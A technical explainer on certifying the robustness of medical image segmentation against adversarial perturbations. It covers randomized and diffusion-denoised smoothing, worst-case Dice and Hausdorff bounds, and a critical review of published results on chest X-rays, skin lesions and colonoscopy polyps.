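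For detection, even a poor worst-case Dice may be good enough. A disc 10 pixels across with a two-pixel band of abstentions has a worst-case Dice of 0.31, but it contains about 28 certified pixels, so no perturbation within the certified radius can make the lesion disappear from the top-class mask. However, a doctor might not notice a mark that small.

### When there is no reference mask

A hospital cannot calculate T or P for a new patient, but it can bound how far an attack has moved the mask. Let C be the number of pixels certified as lesion on the image the hospital received, and U the number of abstained pixels. If the original image lies within the certified radius, the masks for the two images agree on every certified pixel. At worst they disagree on every abstained one, so the Dice score between them is at least

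2C / (2C + U)

In the example, C is 4,000 and U is 2,000, which gives 0.80. The attack could still have lowered the Dice score against the true anatomy by more than 0.20.

Verma (2026) gives a counterexample in *Exact Dice Degradation Envelopes for Label-Free Segmentation Update Selection*. Two masks of 100 pixels share 90, so the Dice score between them is 0.90. Suppose the true lesion is exactly the ten pixels that are in the first mask but not the second. The first mask then scores 20/110 = 0.18 and the second scores 0, so the drop is 0.18 rather than 1 − 0.90 = 0.10.

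Verma works out the largest possible drop over every conceivable reference mask, using only the sizes of the two masks and of their overlap. The worst reference can always be found inside the first mask. When the second mask is smaller than the first, it consists of exactly the removed pixels. Otherwise it may also include some pixels that the masks share, and checking at most four sizes is enough to find it. For simple changes, the largest drop is:

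- 2u/(1 + u) when the second mask loses a share u of the first
- u/(2 + u) when it gains that share instead

Removing 10% of a mask can therefore lower the Dice score by 0.18, while adding 10% can lower it by only 0.05. Verma compared the formula with more than five million reference masks on tiny images and found no discrepancy.

Verma studies model updates rather than attacks. Some systems adjust the network to each new image, and the bound helps them decide whether to accept the new mask. In tests on colonoscopy images from the CVC-ClinicDB dataset, accepting every update raised the mean Dice score by 2.5 points out of 100 but lowered the score by more than one point in 507 of 2,418 evaluations. Accepting only updates that could lower the score by at most one point prevented all of those losses, but missed more than 99% of the improvement that a perfect choice among the updates would have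 achieved.

In an attack, the hospital sees only one of the two masks, but the certificate limits what the other could be. If the original and attacked masks each cover 5,000 pixels and share only the 4,000 certified ones, Verma's formula gives a largest possible drop of 0.33. That would require a lesion consisting only of the 1,000 pixels that the attack removed from the mask, probably a thin, broken ring. Real lesions rarely look like that, so the bound is very cautious. A tighter bound would require assumptions about the size or shape of lesions, and would hold only if those assumptions were true.

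### Why boundary distances are harder

The Hausdorff distance measures how far a contour is from the true edge at its worst point. For two regions, it is the greatest distance from a pixel in either region to the nearest pixel in the other. Unlike the Dice score, it depends on where the abstained pixels are, and a single pixel can determine it. If the model abstained on one more background pixel in a far corner of the image, the worst-case Dice in the example would fall by less than 0.0001, but the worst-case Hausdorff distance could rise from a few pixels to several hundred.

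The Hausdorff distance between regions still has a computable bound. The attacked mask is largest when it includes every abstained pixel and smallest when it includes none. The bound is the greater of two distances, the farthest that any pixel in the largest mask lies from the reference and the farthest that any reference pixel lies from the smallest mask. If all the abstentions lay within 4 pixels of the edge and every certified label were correct, the bound would be about 4 pixels, which might be good enough for planning. In practice, a few abstentions far from the edge could easily make the bound useless.

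Many studies instead report the distance that covers 95% of the boundary errors, so that a few stray pixels matter less. This distance is harder to bound because neither the largest nor the smallest mask is necessarily the worst. The attacker can open holes in the lesion or add specks outside it, and each change creates new boundary and shifts the 95th percentile. Finding the worst case may require searching combinations of abstained pixels.

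Another approach certifies the whole mask rather than individual pixels. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, run the model on many noisy copies of the input and choose the output with the smallest median distance to the others. They then find a distance r such that a large majority of the noisy outputs lie within r of the chosen one. The majority is large enough that, after any perturbation of the permitted size, more than half of the noisy outputs would still lie within r of the original choice. The output chosen after the attack must also be close to at least half of these outputs, so the two groups overlap and the two chosen outputs are guaranteed to differ by at most 3r.

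This works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, such as the Hausdorff distance or 1 − IoU. The inequality means that the direct distance between two masks is never more than the distance through a third. The method doesn't need to abstain on any pixels. For example, if a mask has an IoU of 0.90 with the reference, and the certificate guarantees that an attack changes the mask by a distance (1 − IoU) of at most 0.20, the IoU under attack is at least 0.70, which corresponds to a Dice score of 0.82.

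Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on boxes drawn around faces, not on medical masks. For perturbations up to 0.5, with noise half as large as the perturbation, the median guarantee was an IoU of at least 0.80 between the boxes before and after an attack. Masks are probably harder, especially with the Hausdorff distance. With their settings, certifying a perturbation of size σ requires about 89% of the noisy outputs to lie within r, and certifying 2σ requires practically all of them. If noise often produced a false speck far from the lesion, r would be large, and the guaranteed bound would be three times r.

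## Removing the noise with a diffusion model before segmenting

Abstentions cause much of the drop in a guaranteed Dice score, and many of them occur because the segmentation network performs poorly on noisy images. Denoised smoothing uses a second network, a denoiser, to remove the noise before segmentation, so the segmentation network doesn't have to be retrained on noisy images.

### A denoiser in front of an unchanged model

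Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, introduced the method for classifiers. The smoothing theorem assumes nothing about the base model, so they treat the denoiser D and the classifier f as one base model and smooth the pair:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(D(x + ε)) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The certified radius is still σΦ⁻¹(pA). In segmentation, f returns a mask, and the test for each pixel is unchanged. The certificate applies to the majority vote of the diffusion model and segmentation network used together, not to the original segmentation network alone.

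Some earlier defences also cleaned the image first, but they tried to remove the attacker's perturbation, and stronger attacks broke them. Here the denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added. The perturbation may well survive denoising, but the theorem holds even then. A bad denoiser lowers accuracy and causes abstentions, but it can't make a certificate false.

At a radius of 0.5, a denoiser raised the certified accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet classifier from 4% to 33%. A classifier trained on noisy images reached 52%. Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level and compared two training goals. One was to reproduce the clean image pixel by pixel, and the other was to make the classifier give the denoised image the same label as the clean one. The second goal gave higher certified accuracy on small photographs.

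### Matching the noise to a timestep

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, a type of network that people normally use to generate images. Its developers train it by mixing clean images with noise:

xt = √αt · x + √(1 − αt) · noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 1. As the timestep t rises, αt falls from nearly 1, where xt is almost all image, to nearly 0, where xt is almost all noise. The network takes xt and t as input and learns to predict the noise, and this prediction also gives an estimate of the clean image.

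Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so the two recipes need matching. Multiplying the noisy image x + ε by √αt gives √αt · x plus noise with a standard deviation of √αt · σ. This is what the diffusion model expects if √αt · σ = √(1 − αt), or

σ² = (1 − αt)/αt, which is the same as αt = 1/(1 + σ²)

Each noisy copy then goes through four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the scan.
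2. Find the timestep t that matches σ and multiply the noisy scan by √αt.
3. Run the diffusion model once to predict the clean scan.
4. Segment the prediction with the unchanged network.

For σ = 0.5, αt is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The noisy scan is multiplied by √0.8 = 0.894, which reduces the standard deviation of its noise from 0.5 to 0.447, or √0.2, as required.

This assumes that the denoiser takes intensities from 0 to 1. Many diffusion models take intensities from −1 to 1, which doubles the noise's standard deviation from 0.5 to 1.0, so the matching value is αt = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Perturbations also double in size, so a radius calculated in the denoiser's units has to be halved, as Carlini and colleagues do. With a vote threshold of 0.75, the radius is 0.67 in the denoiser's units and 0.34 on the 0-to-1 scale.

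A developer who overlooked the conversion and used αt = 0.8 would set the denoiser for half the actual noise level. The certificates would still be valid if the developer calculated the radius from the noise actually added, but the denoiser would leave some noise behind, and the model would probably abstain more often.

A single diffusion model can remove noise at every level, and training it on the whole range also makes it a better denoiser at each level. On small photographs with a noise level of 0.5, a classifier labelled 60% of the images correctly after a denoiser trained only at that level had cleaned them, and 72% after one trained on the full range had.

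On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 71% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. At a radius of 3, they reached only 13%, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. Part of the gain at the smaller radius comes from using a strong classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) ran the method on small photographs with the older type of classifier used by Salman and colleagues. It certified 45% at a radius of 0.5, only slightly more than the 41% that Salman and colleagues got with a custom denoiser. Carlini and colleagues certified 63% with a modern classifier.

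### Why one step beats many

A diffusion model generates an image in many small steps. At each step it predicts the clean image, moves part of the way towards it and adds a little fresh noise. Denoising this way usually works worse than predicting the clean image in one step, even though the result is sharper.

*DiffSmooth* (2023) shows that a one-step prediction approximates the average of the images that the full diffusion process could generate. The full process generates one of those images at random. Suppose that, given the noisy image, a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average, 0.5, looks blurry but has a squared error of 0.25. A random pick is right half the time and off by 1 the other half, so its mean squared error is 0.5. For any ideal denoiser, a random pick has twice the mean squared error of the average.

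Multi-step denoising may therefore add fine detail that was not in the original image. Carlini and colleagues show examples in which it turns a very noisy photograph into a realistic picture of something else. The added detail also differs between noisy copies, which splits the vote. Denoising in one step also takes much less computation, which matters because certification repeats the process for every copy.

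The randomness seems to matter more than the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues also tried a sampler that adds no fresh noise along the way. On small photographs with noise of 1.0, it raised one classifier's accuracy from 36% to 54% and another's from 51% to 54%. The sampler called the diffusion model 35 times per image, which would require a lot of computation for a segmentation vote.

### Erased and invented lesions

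Noise destroys information that no denoiser can recover. Suppose a lesion is brighter than its surroundings by c and covers N pixels. Even for a detector that knows its exact shape and position, the lesion stands out from the noise by only c√N/σ standard deviations. With c = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, that is about 7 for a lesion 40 pixels across, which is still clearly detectable. For a lesion 10 pixels across it is 1.8, and noise alone produces a bright patch that strong at about one in 26 of the hundreds of such positions in the lungs on a 512 × 512 X-ray.

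Where the noisy scan is ambiguous, the denoiser relies on what it learned from its training images. If those were everyday photographs, they probably included no lung nodules, and the denoiser may treat a faint nodule as noise. A one-step denoiser would then leave a smudge too faint for the segmentation network to label. A multi-step denoiser might remove the nodule, or sharpen a random bright patch into something that looks like a nodule.

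Erasing a real lesion is more dangerous than inventing a false one because the denoiser can erase the lesion in every noisy copy of the image. If the lesion disappears from nearly all the copies, the vote for background is nearly unanimous, and the model certifies those pixels as background. The certificate is valid but the mask is wrong, and the doctor sees no abstentions that would signal a problem. Lesions invented from noise tend to appear in different places in different copies, so few pixels would get enough votes to be certified as lesion. A false lesion would be certified only if something consistently caused it, such as a crossing of two ribs that the denoiser always turns into a nodule.

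A hospital could check for erased lesions by also running the original network on the unaltered scan. If that network labels a region as lesion but the smoothed model certifies it as background, the region is worth reviewing.

Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Classification* that denoising can erase objects from everyday photographs. They passed unattacked images through a denoiser trained on ImageNet and then segmented them. At their high noise setting, which corresponds to σ ≈ 1.0 if the denoiser uses its standard schedule, the mean IoU fell from 0.79 to 0.61. In one photograph the denoiser removed a boat, and the resulting mask was empty. Two larger versions of the segmentation model lost nearly as much. At their low setting, equivalent to σ ≈ 0.02, the mean IoU barely fell, but noise that weak supports only a tiny certified radius.

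These photographs resembled the denoiser's training images far more than an X-ray does. But organs are large and vary less in position than objects in photographs, which should make them easier to recover. Laousy and colleagues note in their medical paper that denoising may blur the edges of skin lesions and remove fine details.

### First results for segmentation

Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) applied the method to segmentation in *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, before it was used on medical images. They put an ImageNet-trained diffusion model in front of a vision transformer that had been trained only on clean images. They compared this with SegCertify, whose HRNet had been trained with noise of 0.25. The table shows their results on full-size images, with 100 noisy copies of each and a vote threshold of 0.75.

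| σ | Method | Cityscapes accuracy | Mean IoU | Abstentions | Pascal Context accuracy | Mean IoU | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | SegCertify | 88% | 0.59 | 11% | 55% | 0.22 | 22% |
| 0.25 | With denoiser | 77% | 0.41 | 24% | 67% | 0.48 | 28% |
| 0.50 | SegCertify | 34% | 0.06 | 40% | 17% | 0.03 | 41% |
| 0.50 | With denoiser | 65% | 0.28 | 36% | 54% | 0.32 | 40% |
| 1.00 | SegCertify | 6% | 0.00 | 31% | 8% | 0.00 | 13% |
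| 1.00 | With denoiser | 47% | 0.15 | 53% | 28% | 0.15 | 62% |

The paper reports a mean accuracy gain of 21 points across six comparisons. Accuracy fell by 11 points on Cityscapes at the lowest noise level and rose by 12 to 41 points in the other five comparisons.

The comparison favors the denoiser at the higher noise levels, because SegCertify had to use a network trained for much weaker noise. On half-size Cityscapes images at σ = 0.50, Fischer and colleagues reached an accuracy of 86% and a mean IoU of 0.54, while the best accuracy with a denoiser was 68%, with a mean IoU of 0.29. The segmentation networks also differ. When both methods used the noise-trained HRNet, the denoiser lowered accuracy on both datasets at σ = 0.25 and raised it at the two higher levels.

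The denoiser is most useful for a network that can't be retrained. With an HRNet trained only on clean images and run at quarter scale, it raised the accuracy on Cityscapes from 34% to 78% at σ = 0.25. It also increased the time to certify a full-size Cityscapes image from 93 to 131 seconds.

Image size was the main limitation. The diffusion model accepts only 256 × 256 pixels, so a 1024 × 2048 Cityscapes image has to be shrunk until each pixel replaces 32. With the clean-trained HRNet at σ = 0.25, accuracy was 78% when the segmentation network ran at quarter scale, but only 58% when it ran on a denoised image enlarged to full size. Shrinking also averages out noise, so when noise is added to the full-size image first, the diffusion timestep has to match the noise that remains after shrinking.

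Denoising in one step worked better than denoising in many steps at every noise level. At σ = 1.0 on Cityscapes, using many steps instead of one lowered accuracy from 47% to 29% and raised abstentions from 53% to 73%. In an example from Pascal Context, the multi-step process removed a flower pot and a person reading, and changed the shape of the furniture.

It is also unclear which pixel scale the multi-step radii use. Laousy and colleagues report that the process takes 258 steps at σ = 1.0. On a standard linear schedule of 1,000 steps, αt is about 0.5 at step 258, which corresponds to σ = 1.0 if pixels range from −1 to 1, or σ = 0.5 if they range from 0 to 1. If they added the noise on the −1 to 1 scale, their radii should be halved before being compared with SegCertify's. If they added it on the 0 to 1 scale, the denoiser removed too little noise, and the method could do better than its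 results in the table.

### Closing the gap between denoised and real images

A segmentation network trained on real images may do badly on denoised ones, which are blurrier and may contain errors. Hedayatnia and colleagues trace the difference to the denoiser's estimate of the noise:

denoised image = clean image + σ × (actual noise − estimated noise)

Here σ is in the denoiser's units, and both noise terms are scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The error grows with σ, both because σ multiplies it and because stronger noise leaves the denoiser less of the image to work from.

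Carlini and colleagues improved results by training the classifier further on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues make this training harder by adjusting the noise for each image so that the classifier is more likely to misclassify the denoised result. The table shows certified accuracy on 100 ImageNet photographs.

| Classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
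| Unchanged | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Trained on denoised images | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Trained on the harder cases | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

With only 100 photographs, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the improvement over the unchanged classifier is large at every radius. The same training should be possible for segmentation, using denoised scans and their reference masks. However, it would require retraining the network, which denoised smoothing was designed to avoid.

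*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) changes the denoising instead. The process starts from pure noise and nudges the diffusion model's prediction towards the input image at each step. Each nudge reveals something about the image, and therefore about any perturbation in it. The process tracks the total revealed with a method from differential privacy, the theory of limiting what an output reveals about its input. The nudges stop before this total exceeds what one ordinary noisy copy would reveal, so the radius formula stays the same.

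Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested 250 ImageNet photographs and counted those that received the correct label with any certified radius. At σ = 1.0, the one-step method did slightly better than theirs, at 62% to 60%. Their method was ahead by 47% to 38% at σ = 1.5 and by 32% to 27% at σ = 2.0. For these results, they denoised each noisy copy five times and used the majority label as its vote. An earlier multi-step method with the same voting came within three photographs of theirs at both higher noise levels, so most of the gain may come from the voting. They acknowledge that more detail can mean less fidelity, and that "a blurry dog might become a detailed cat".

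### Tuning the text prompt instead

Medical vision-language models can label an image by comparing it with short text descriptions and choosing the best match. *PromptSmooth*, by Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, makes such models tolerate noise without a denoiser or any change to the network. It replaces the fixed words of each description, such as "An X-ray image of", with adjustable numbers and tunes these on noisy images. One version uses 16 labelled examples per class. Another uses only the image to be classified. It makes 100 noisy copies of that image and adjusts the numbers so that the model's predictions become more confident and consistent. The full method combines the two.

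The table shows certified accuracy on microscope images of colon tissue, which the model sorts into nine classes.

| Method | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom denoiser | 48% | 31% | 17% | 15% |
| Diffusion denoiser | 57% | 41% | 26% | 16% |
| Prompt tuned on labelled examples | 78% | 52% | 26% | 18% |
| Full PromptSmooth | 82% | 75% | 48% | 46% |

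The results in the last row may not be true certificates, because the smoothing theorem compares one fixed base model's votes on the original and perturbed images. If the prompt depends on the image, a perturbed image gets a different prompt and therefore a different base model, which the theorem does not cover. A prompt tuned only on labelled examples stays fixed, so its results are sound. This fixed prompt clearly beats the diffusion denoiser at small radii but has little or no advantage at radii of 1.0 and above.

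The chest X-ray results are weak even if the certificates are valid. At a radius of 0.5, full PromptSmooth had a certified accuracy of 53% on a two-class COVID dataset and 33% on a three-class pneumonia dataset. Its accuracy on unaltered images was almost the same, at 53% and 35%. Random guessing would score 50% and 33%. A model that gave nearly every patient the same label could produce similar results.

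PromptSmooth takes about 40 seconds to tune and 2 seconds to certify an image, compared with 4 minutes 40 seconds for the diffusion denoiser. But it classifies whole images and does not produce masks. A text-prompted segmentation model such as CLIPSeg might allow similar tuning, with the same prompt for every patient.

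## Certified results on X-rays, skin lesions and colonoscopy

The first certified results for medical segmentation come from a study that Laousy and colleagues presented at MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, in 2023. They ran denoised smoothing on five public datasets. Certified Dice scores stayed high for lungs, hearts and skin lesions but fell steeply for clavicles and polyps as the radius grew.

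### Datasets, networks and settings

| Dataset | Images | Test images | Input size | Structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSRT (X-ray) | 247 | 49 | 512 × 512 | Lungs, heart, clavicles |
| Montgomery (X-ray) | 138 | 28 | 512 × 512 | Lungs |
| Shenzhen (X-ray) | 662 | 132 | 512 × 512 | Lungs |
| ISIC 2018 (skin photographs) | 2,694 | 539 | 384 × 512 | Skin lesions |
| CVC-ClinicDB (colonoscopy) | 612 | 122 | 288 × 384 | Polyps |

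Laousy and colleagues used 70% of each dataset for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They trained two versions each of U-Net, ResUNet++ (which builds on U-Net) and DeepLabV2 (which was designed for everyday photographs). They trained one version only on clean images, for use with the denoiser, and the other on images with noise of σ = 0.25, as the base model for SegCertify.

Laousy and colleagues denoised the X-rays with a diffusion model for everyday photographs, which they used as released and ran once per noisy copy. The model works at 256 × 256 pixels, so each of its pixels covers four pixels of an X-ray. Denoising in many steps did worse, as it had on street scenes. So did three U-Net denoisers that the team trained on JSRT, one for each noise level. The photograph model therefore works surprisingly well on X-rays, but the U-Nets had only about 170 training images. A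 diffusion model trained on a large X-ray collection might do better than either.

Each vote used 10 noisy copies to pick the candidate labels and 100 more to test them, with a vote threshold of τ = 0.75 and a failure probability of α = 0.001 per image. The five test sets hold about 870 images, so on average fewer than one should receive a false certificate. Because τ was fixed, the radius was always 0.67σ, or 0.17, 0.34 and 0.67 at noise levels of 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00. Even the largest radius is small, amounting to a third of a grey level per pixel when spread evenly over an X-ray.

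The three radii may be smaller still. The paper doesn't mention converting between pixel scales, so they might need to be halved, as in the street-scene study by Laousy and colleagues.

### Chest X-rays

The table shows certified Dice scores with the denoiser. The abstention rates are for JSRT.

| Network | Radius | JSRT lungs | JSRT heart | JSRT clavicles | Abstentions | Montgomery lungs | Shenzhen lungs |
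|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 7% | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| U-Net | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 9% | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| U-Net | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 15% | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| ResUNet++ | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 5% | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| ResUNet++ | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 8% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| ResUNet++ | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 12% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| DeepLabV2 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 4% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
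| DeepLabV2 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 10% | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| DeepLabV2 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 14% | 0.85 | 0.04 |

Certification at the smallest radius lowered ResUNet++'s Dice score by 0.02 for the lungs, 0.01 for the heart and 0.15 for the clavicles, compared with the ordinary network on clean images. Increasing the radius from the smallest to the largest lowered the score by another 0.05 for the lungs, 0.06 for the heart and 0.50 for the clavicles.

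Laousy and colleagues attribute the clavicle results to the clavicles' small size. Shrinking the image for the denoiser probably worsens the results, since it halves the width of each clavicle in pixels. But shrinking can't fully explain them, because DeepLabV2 reached 0.85 at the smallest radius with the same denoiser.

The choice of settings also makes large radii appear to lower the score more than they have to. Every increase in radius in the table comes from adding noise. A vote threshold of about 0.91 would give the same radius of 0.67 at σ = 0.50, with half the noise. This would require more than 200 noisy copies instead of 100, and some pixels that pass at 0.75 would fail at 0.91. But the denoiser would have far more of each clavicle to work from, and the score might well be above 0.28. Nobody seems to have tried this on medical images.

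DeepLabV2's results on the Shenzhen X-rays are the worst in the table. At the largest radius, its certified Dice score was 0.04, but it abstained on only 11% of the pixels. If the lungs fill about 30% of an X-ray, the abstentions would cover little more than a third of the lung area even if they all fell there. The model must then have certified more than half of the lung area as background. These certificates can be valid even though the labels are wrong.

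The paper doesn't explain this collapse. DeepLabV2 did well on the other two X-ray datasets, and the other two architectures did well on Shenzhen, so neither the images nor the architecture alone can explain it. DeepLabV2 was already behind at the smallest radius, which might mean its training run went badly, but the paper reports only one result per combination, so we can't tell. A developer can't assume that a denoiser that worked with one network will work with a similar one.

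Laousy and colleagues rank ResUNet++ as the most robust design at every noise level, followed by U-Net and DeepLabV2. ResUNet++ has the best or joint best score everywhere except on the clavicles at the smallest radius. The order of the other two depends on the structure being segmented.

Some of the gaps are too small to mean much. If Dice scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 across images, the mean over Montgomery's 28 test images would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.02. The paper reports no confidence intervals, which was normal for the field. *Confidence intervals uncovered* examined all 221 segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023 and found that more than half did not assess variability. Only one reported confidence intervals for the model's performance.

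### Skin lesions and polyps

For skin lesions and polyps, Laousy and colleagues report results only for ResUNet++.

| Radius | Method | Skin lesion Dice | Abstentions | Polyp Dice | Polyp IoU | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | With denoiser | 0.85 | 3% | 0.65 | 0.57 | 4% |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 0.79 | 7% | 0.63 | 0.56 | 5% |
| 0.34 | With denoiser | 0.83 | 4% | 0.45 | 0.39 | 7% |
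| 0.34 | SegCertify | 0.41 | 6% | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 0.67 | With denoiser | 0.77 | 6% | 0.26 | 0.23 | 14% |
| 0.67 | SegCertify | 0.00 | 1% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

Skin lesions are easy for the denoiser because they are often large and usually contrast with the surrounding skin, so blurring their outlines reduces overlap only slightly. Polyps are much harder, and even at the smallest radius the score is only 0.65. The results table omits the ordinary network's score on clean images, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from smoothing. The CLIPSeg model that Budathoki and Dhakal attacked scored 0.89 on unaltered polyp images, which suggests that smoothing lowers the score considerably, although the two studies may not have used comparable test images.

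A mean Dice score doesn't show how many polyps the model missed, but the mean IoU gives some indication. At the largest radius, the mean Dice score was 0.26 and the mean IoU was 0.23. If every image had a Dice score of 0.26, every IoU would be 0.15, so the scores must have varied widely between images.

At the largest radius, both averages could come from a model that segments 30% of the polyps with a Dice score of 0.87 and certifies no part of the others. The same calculation gives 53% of polyps at the middle radius and 76% at the smallest, with a Dice score of about 0.85 for those polyps. Other mixtures of scores also fit, but if the paper averaged both scores over images in the same way, the model completely missed at most about 70% of the polyps at the largest radius.

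The drop in the mean from 0.65 to 0.26 may come mostly from polyps that disappear from the certified mask, rather than from a gradual loss of overlap. For a doctor using the software to spot polyps, how many it misses matters more than the mean. If skin lesions follow the same pattern, the model finds 95% of them at the smallest radius and 87% at the largest.

SegCertify's polyp results also show why the abstention rate is a poor measure of quality, although Laousy and colleagues write that models with a lower rate are better. As the noise level rose, SegCertify's abstention rate on polyps fell from 5% to 1% and then to 0%, while its Dice score fell from 0.63 to 0.15 and then to 0. At the highest noise level, it labelled practically every pixel with near-unanimous votes and found no polyps.

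### How fair the comparison with SegCertify is

The table again shows certified Dice scores for ResUNet++. The denoiser scored higher at every radius on skin lesions and polyps, but the results on the JSRT X-rays were more mixed.

| Radius | Method | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | With denoiser | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 5% |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 4% |
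| 0.34 | With denoiser | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 8% |
| 0.34 | SegCertify | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 13% |
| 0.67 | With denoiser | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 12% |
| 0.67 | SegCertify | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 24% |

SegCertify's base model was tested at its training noise level only at the smallest radius, where it matched or beat the denoiser on all three structures. At the middle radius, the noise was twice the training level, and the model scored only 0.05 or 0.06 below the denoiser. At the largest radius, the noise was four times the training level, and the model failed almost completely.

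A fair test would give SegCertify a separate base model for each noise level. The team could probably have done this, since it trained a separate U-Net denoiser for each level. It would probably have helped a great deal, judging by how far SegCertify recovered on street scenes when the noise was again close to its training level. We can therefore infer little from SegCertify's zeros about how well a properly trained base model would do at those radii. Nor do they support the paper's conclusion that its own method achieves the highest certified Dice on all five datasets, which is false for JSRT at the smallest radius.

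A single ResUNet++ trained without noise, combined with a publicly available denoiser, gave usable lung and heart masks at all three noise levels. SegCertify offers no comparable option to a hospital that can't retrain its segmentation model.

Laousy and colleagues also argue that noise training substantially reduces performance on clean images, where it lowered ResUNet++'s lung score from 0.97 to 0.91. This drop matters less than it seems because the certificate applies to the smoothed model's output, for which SegCertify scored 0.96.

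The rise in Dice score from 0.91 to 0.96 with certification is odd, and the lower number may be wrong. The paper gives a mean IoU of 0.90 for the same clean images, which would normally go with a Dice score of about 0.95, close to the score with certification. A single mask with a Dice score of 0.91 has an IoU of 0.83, so the two averages can be as close as 0.91 and 0.90 only if the network segmented the lungs almost perfectly in most images and missed them almost entirely in the others. A mistake or a different way of averaging seems more likely.

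The study also did not test the unsmoothed networks against attacks. An unsmoothed ResUNet++ might already withstand most perturbations as small as 0.17, in which case the certificate would still provide a useful guarantee, but smoothing would prevent little damage. A strong gradient attack at each of the three radii would have shown how much protection smoothing adds.

### What the abstentions do to the clavicle scores

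All these scores depend on how abstained pixels are counted, which the paper leaves unclear. The clavicle results suggest that they are counted as unlabelled. If they were excluded, uncertain edges would not lower a thin structure's score, and the score should stay high as the noise grows. Instead it fell from 0.78 to 0.28 while the abstained areas around the clavicles spread. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a denoiser that erased the clavicles from most noisy copies would lower the score under either rule.

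Even on this reading, the scores are well above what the certificates guarantee. Suppose, for illustration, that the clavicles cover 3% of an X-ray. At the smallest radius, ResUNet++ abstained on 5% of the image, which is more than the area of the clavicles. The certificate does not rule out an attack that causes any of these abstained pixels to be mislabeled as clavicle.

The table gives the worst-case Dice for an image of this kind whose scores equal the published averages. Each entry is a range because the averages don't determine how many abstained pixels lie inside the structure.

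| Structure | Radius | Certified Dice | Worst-case Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Lungs | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.82 to 0.87 |
| Lungs | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Clavicles | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.39 to 0.47 |
| Clavicles | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.22 to 0.34 |
| Clavicles | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.06 to 0.18 |

The guarantee stays meaningful for the lungs at every radius, but for the clavicles it is below one half even at the smallest radius. If the paper instead excluded abstained pixels from the scores, the clavicle scores would guarantee almost nothing, because the model could have abstained on nearly all of both bones and still scored 0.78 on the few remaining pixels.

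An attacker probably could not come close to the worst case. The network would have to label uncertain pixels at the base of the lungs or the edge of the heart as clavicle, which is unlikely if it has learned where clavicles are. Sampling more noisy copies should also help, since many of the abstained pixels may be stable enough to certify that way.

### Few successors

The study ends by proposing extensions to 3D scans and classification, but only the extension to classification seems to have happened. In their review of certified robustness in medical imaging, Fillioux and colleagues name only two earlier works, this study and PromptSmooth, which classifies whole images. Most advances in smoothing for segmentation have come from outside medical imaging. For example, *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation* used driving scenes and everyday photographs. *Probabilistic Robustness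 Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) includes lung segmentation, but it replaces smoothing with conformal inference, a different statistical method.

No one appears to have published smoothing certificates for segmentations of CT or MRI scans. The 2023 X-ray, skin and polyp scores come from one team's experiments, which no other team appears to have replicated.

The statistics of smoothing would carry over to 3D quite easily. A scan of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels has about 2.1 million labels, eight times as many as an X-ray mask, but the stricter Bonferroni correction raises the required number of agreeing votes only from 97 to 98. The networks are a bigger obstacle. A denoiser for 2D photographs can clean a scan only slice by slice, without accounting for how an organ continues from one slice to the next. Certification would also require more than a hundred runs of a 3D segmentation network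 for every scan.

*CalCErt*, the method that Fillioux and colleagues propose, shares a senior author with the 2023 study but certifies something else. It concerns the calibration of classifiers. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The method sorts a classifier's predictions into bins by confidence and measures the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. It then bounds the gap under any perturbation of size R:

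gap under attack ≤ gap on clean images + statistical margin + L × R

Here L estimates how fast the confidence can change as the image changes. The statistical margin allows for the limited number of images in a bin. With 100 images and an error probability of 5%, the margin is 0.14. The method needs no retraining and no noise, so it takes much less compute than smoothing.

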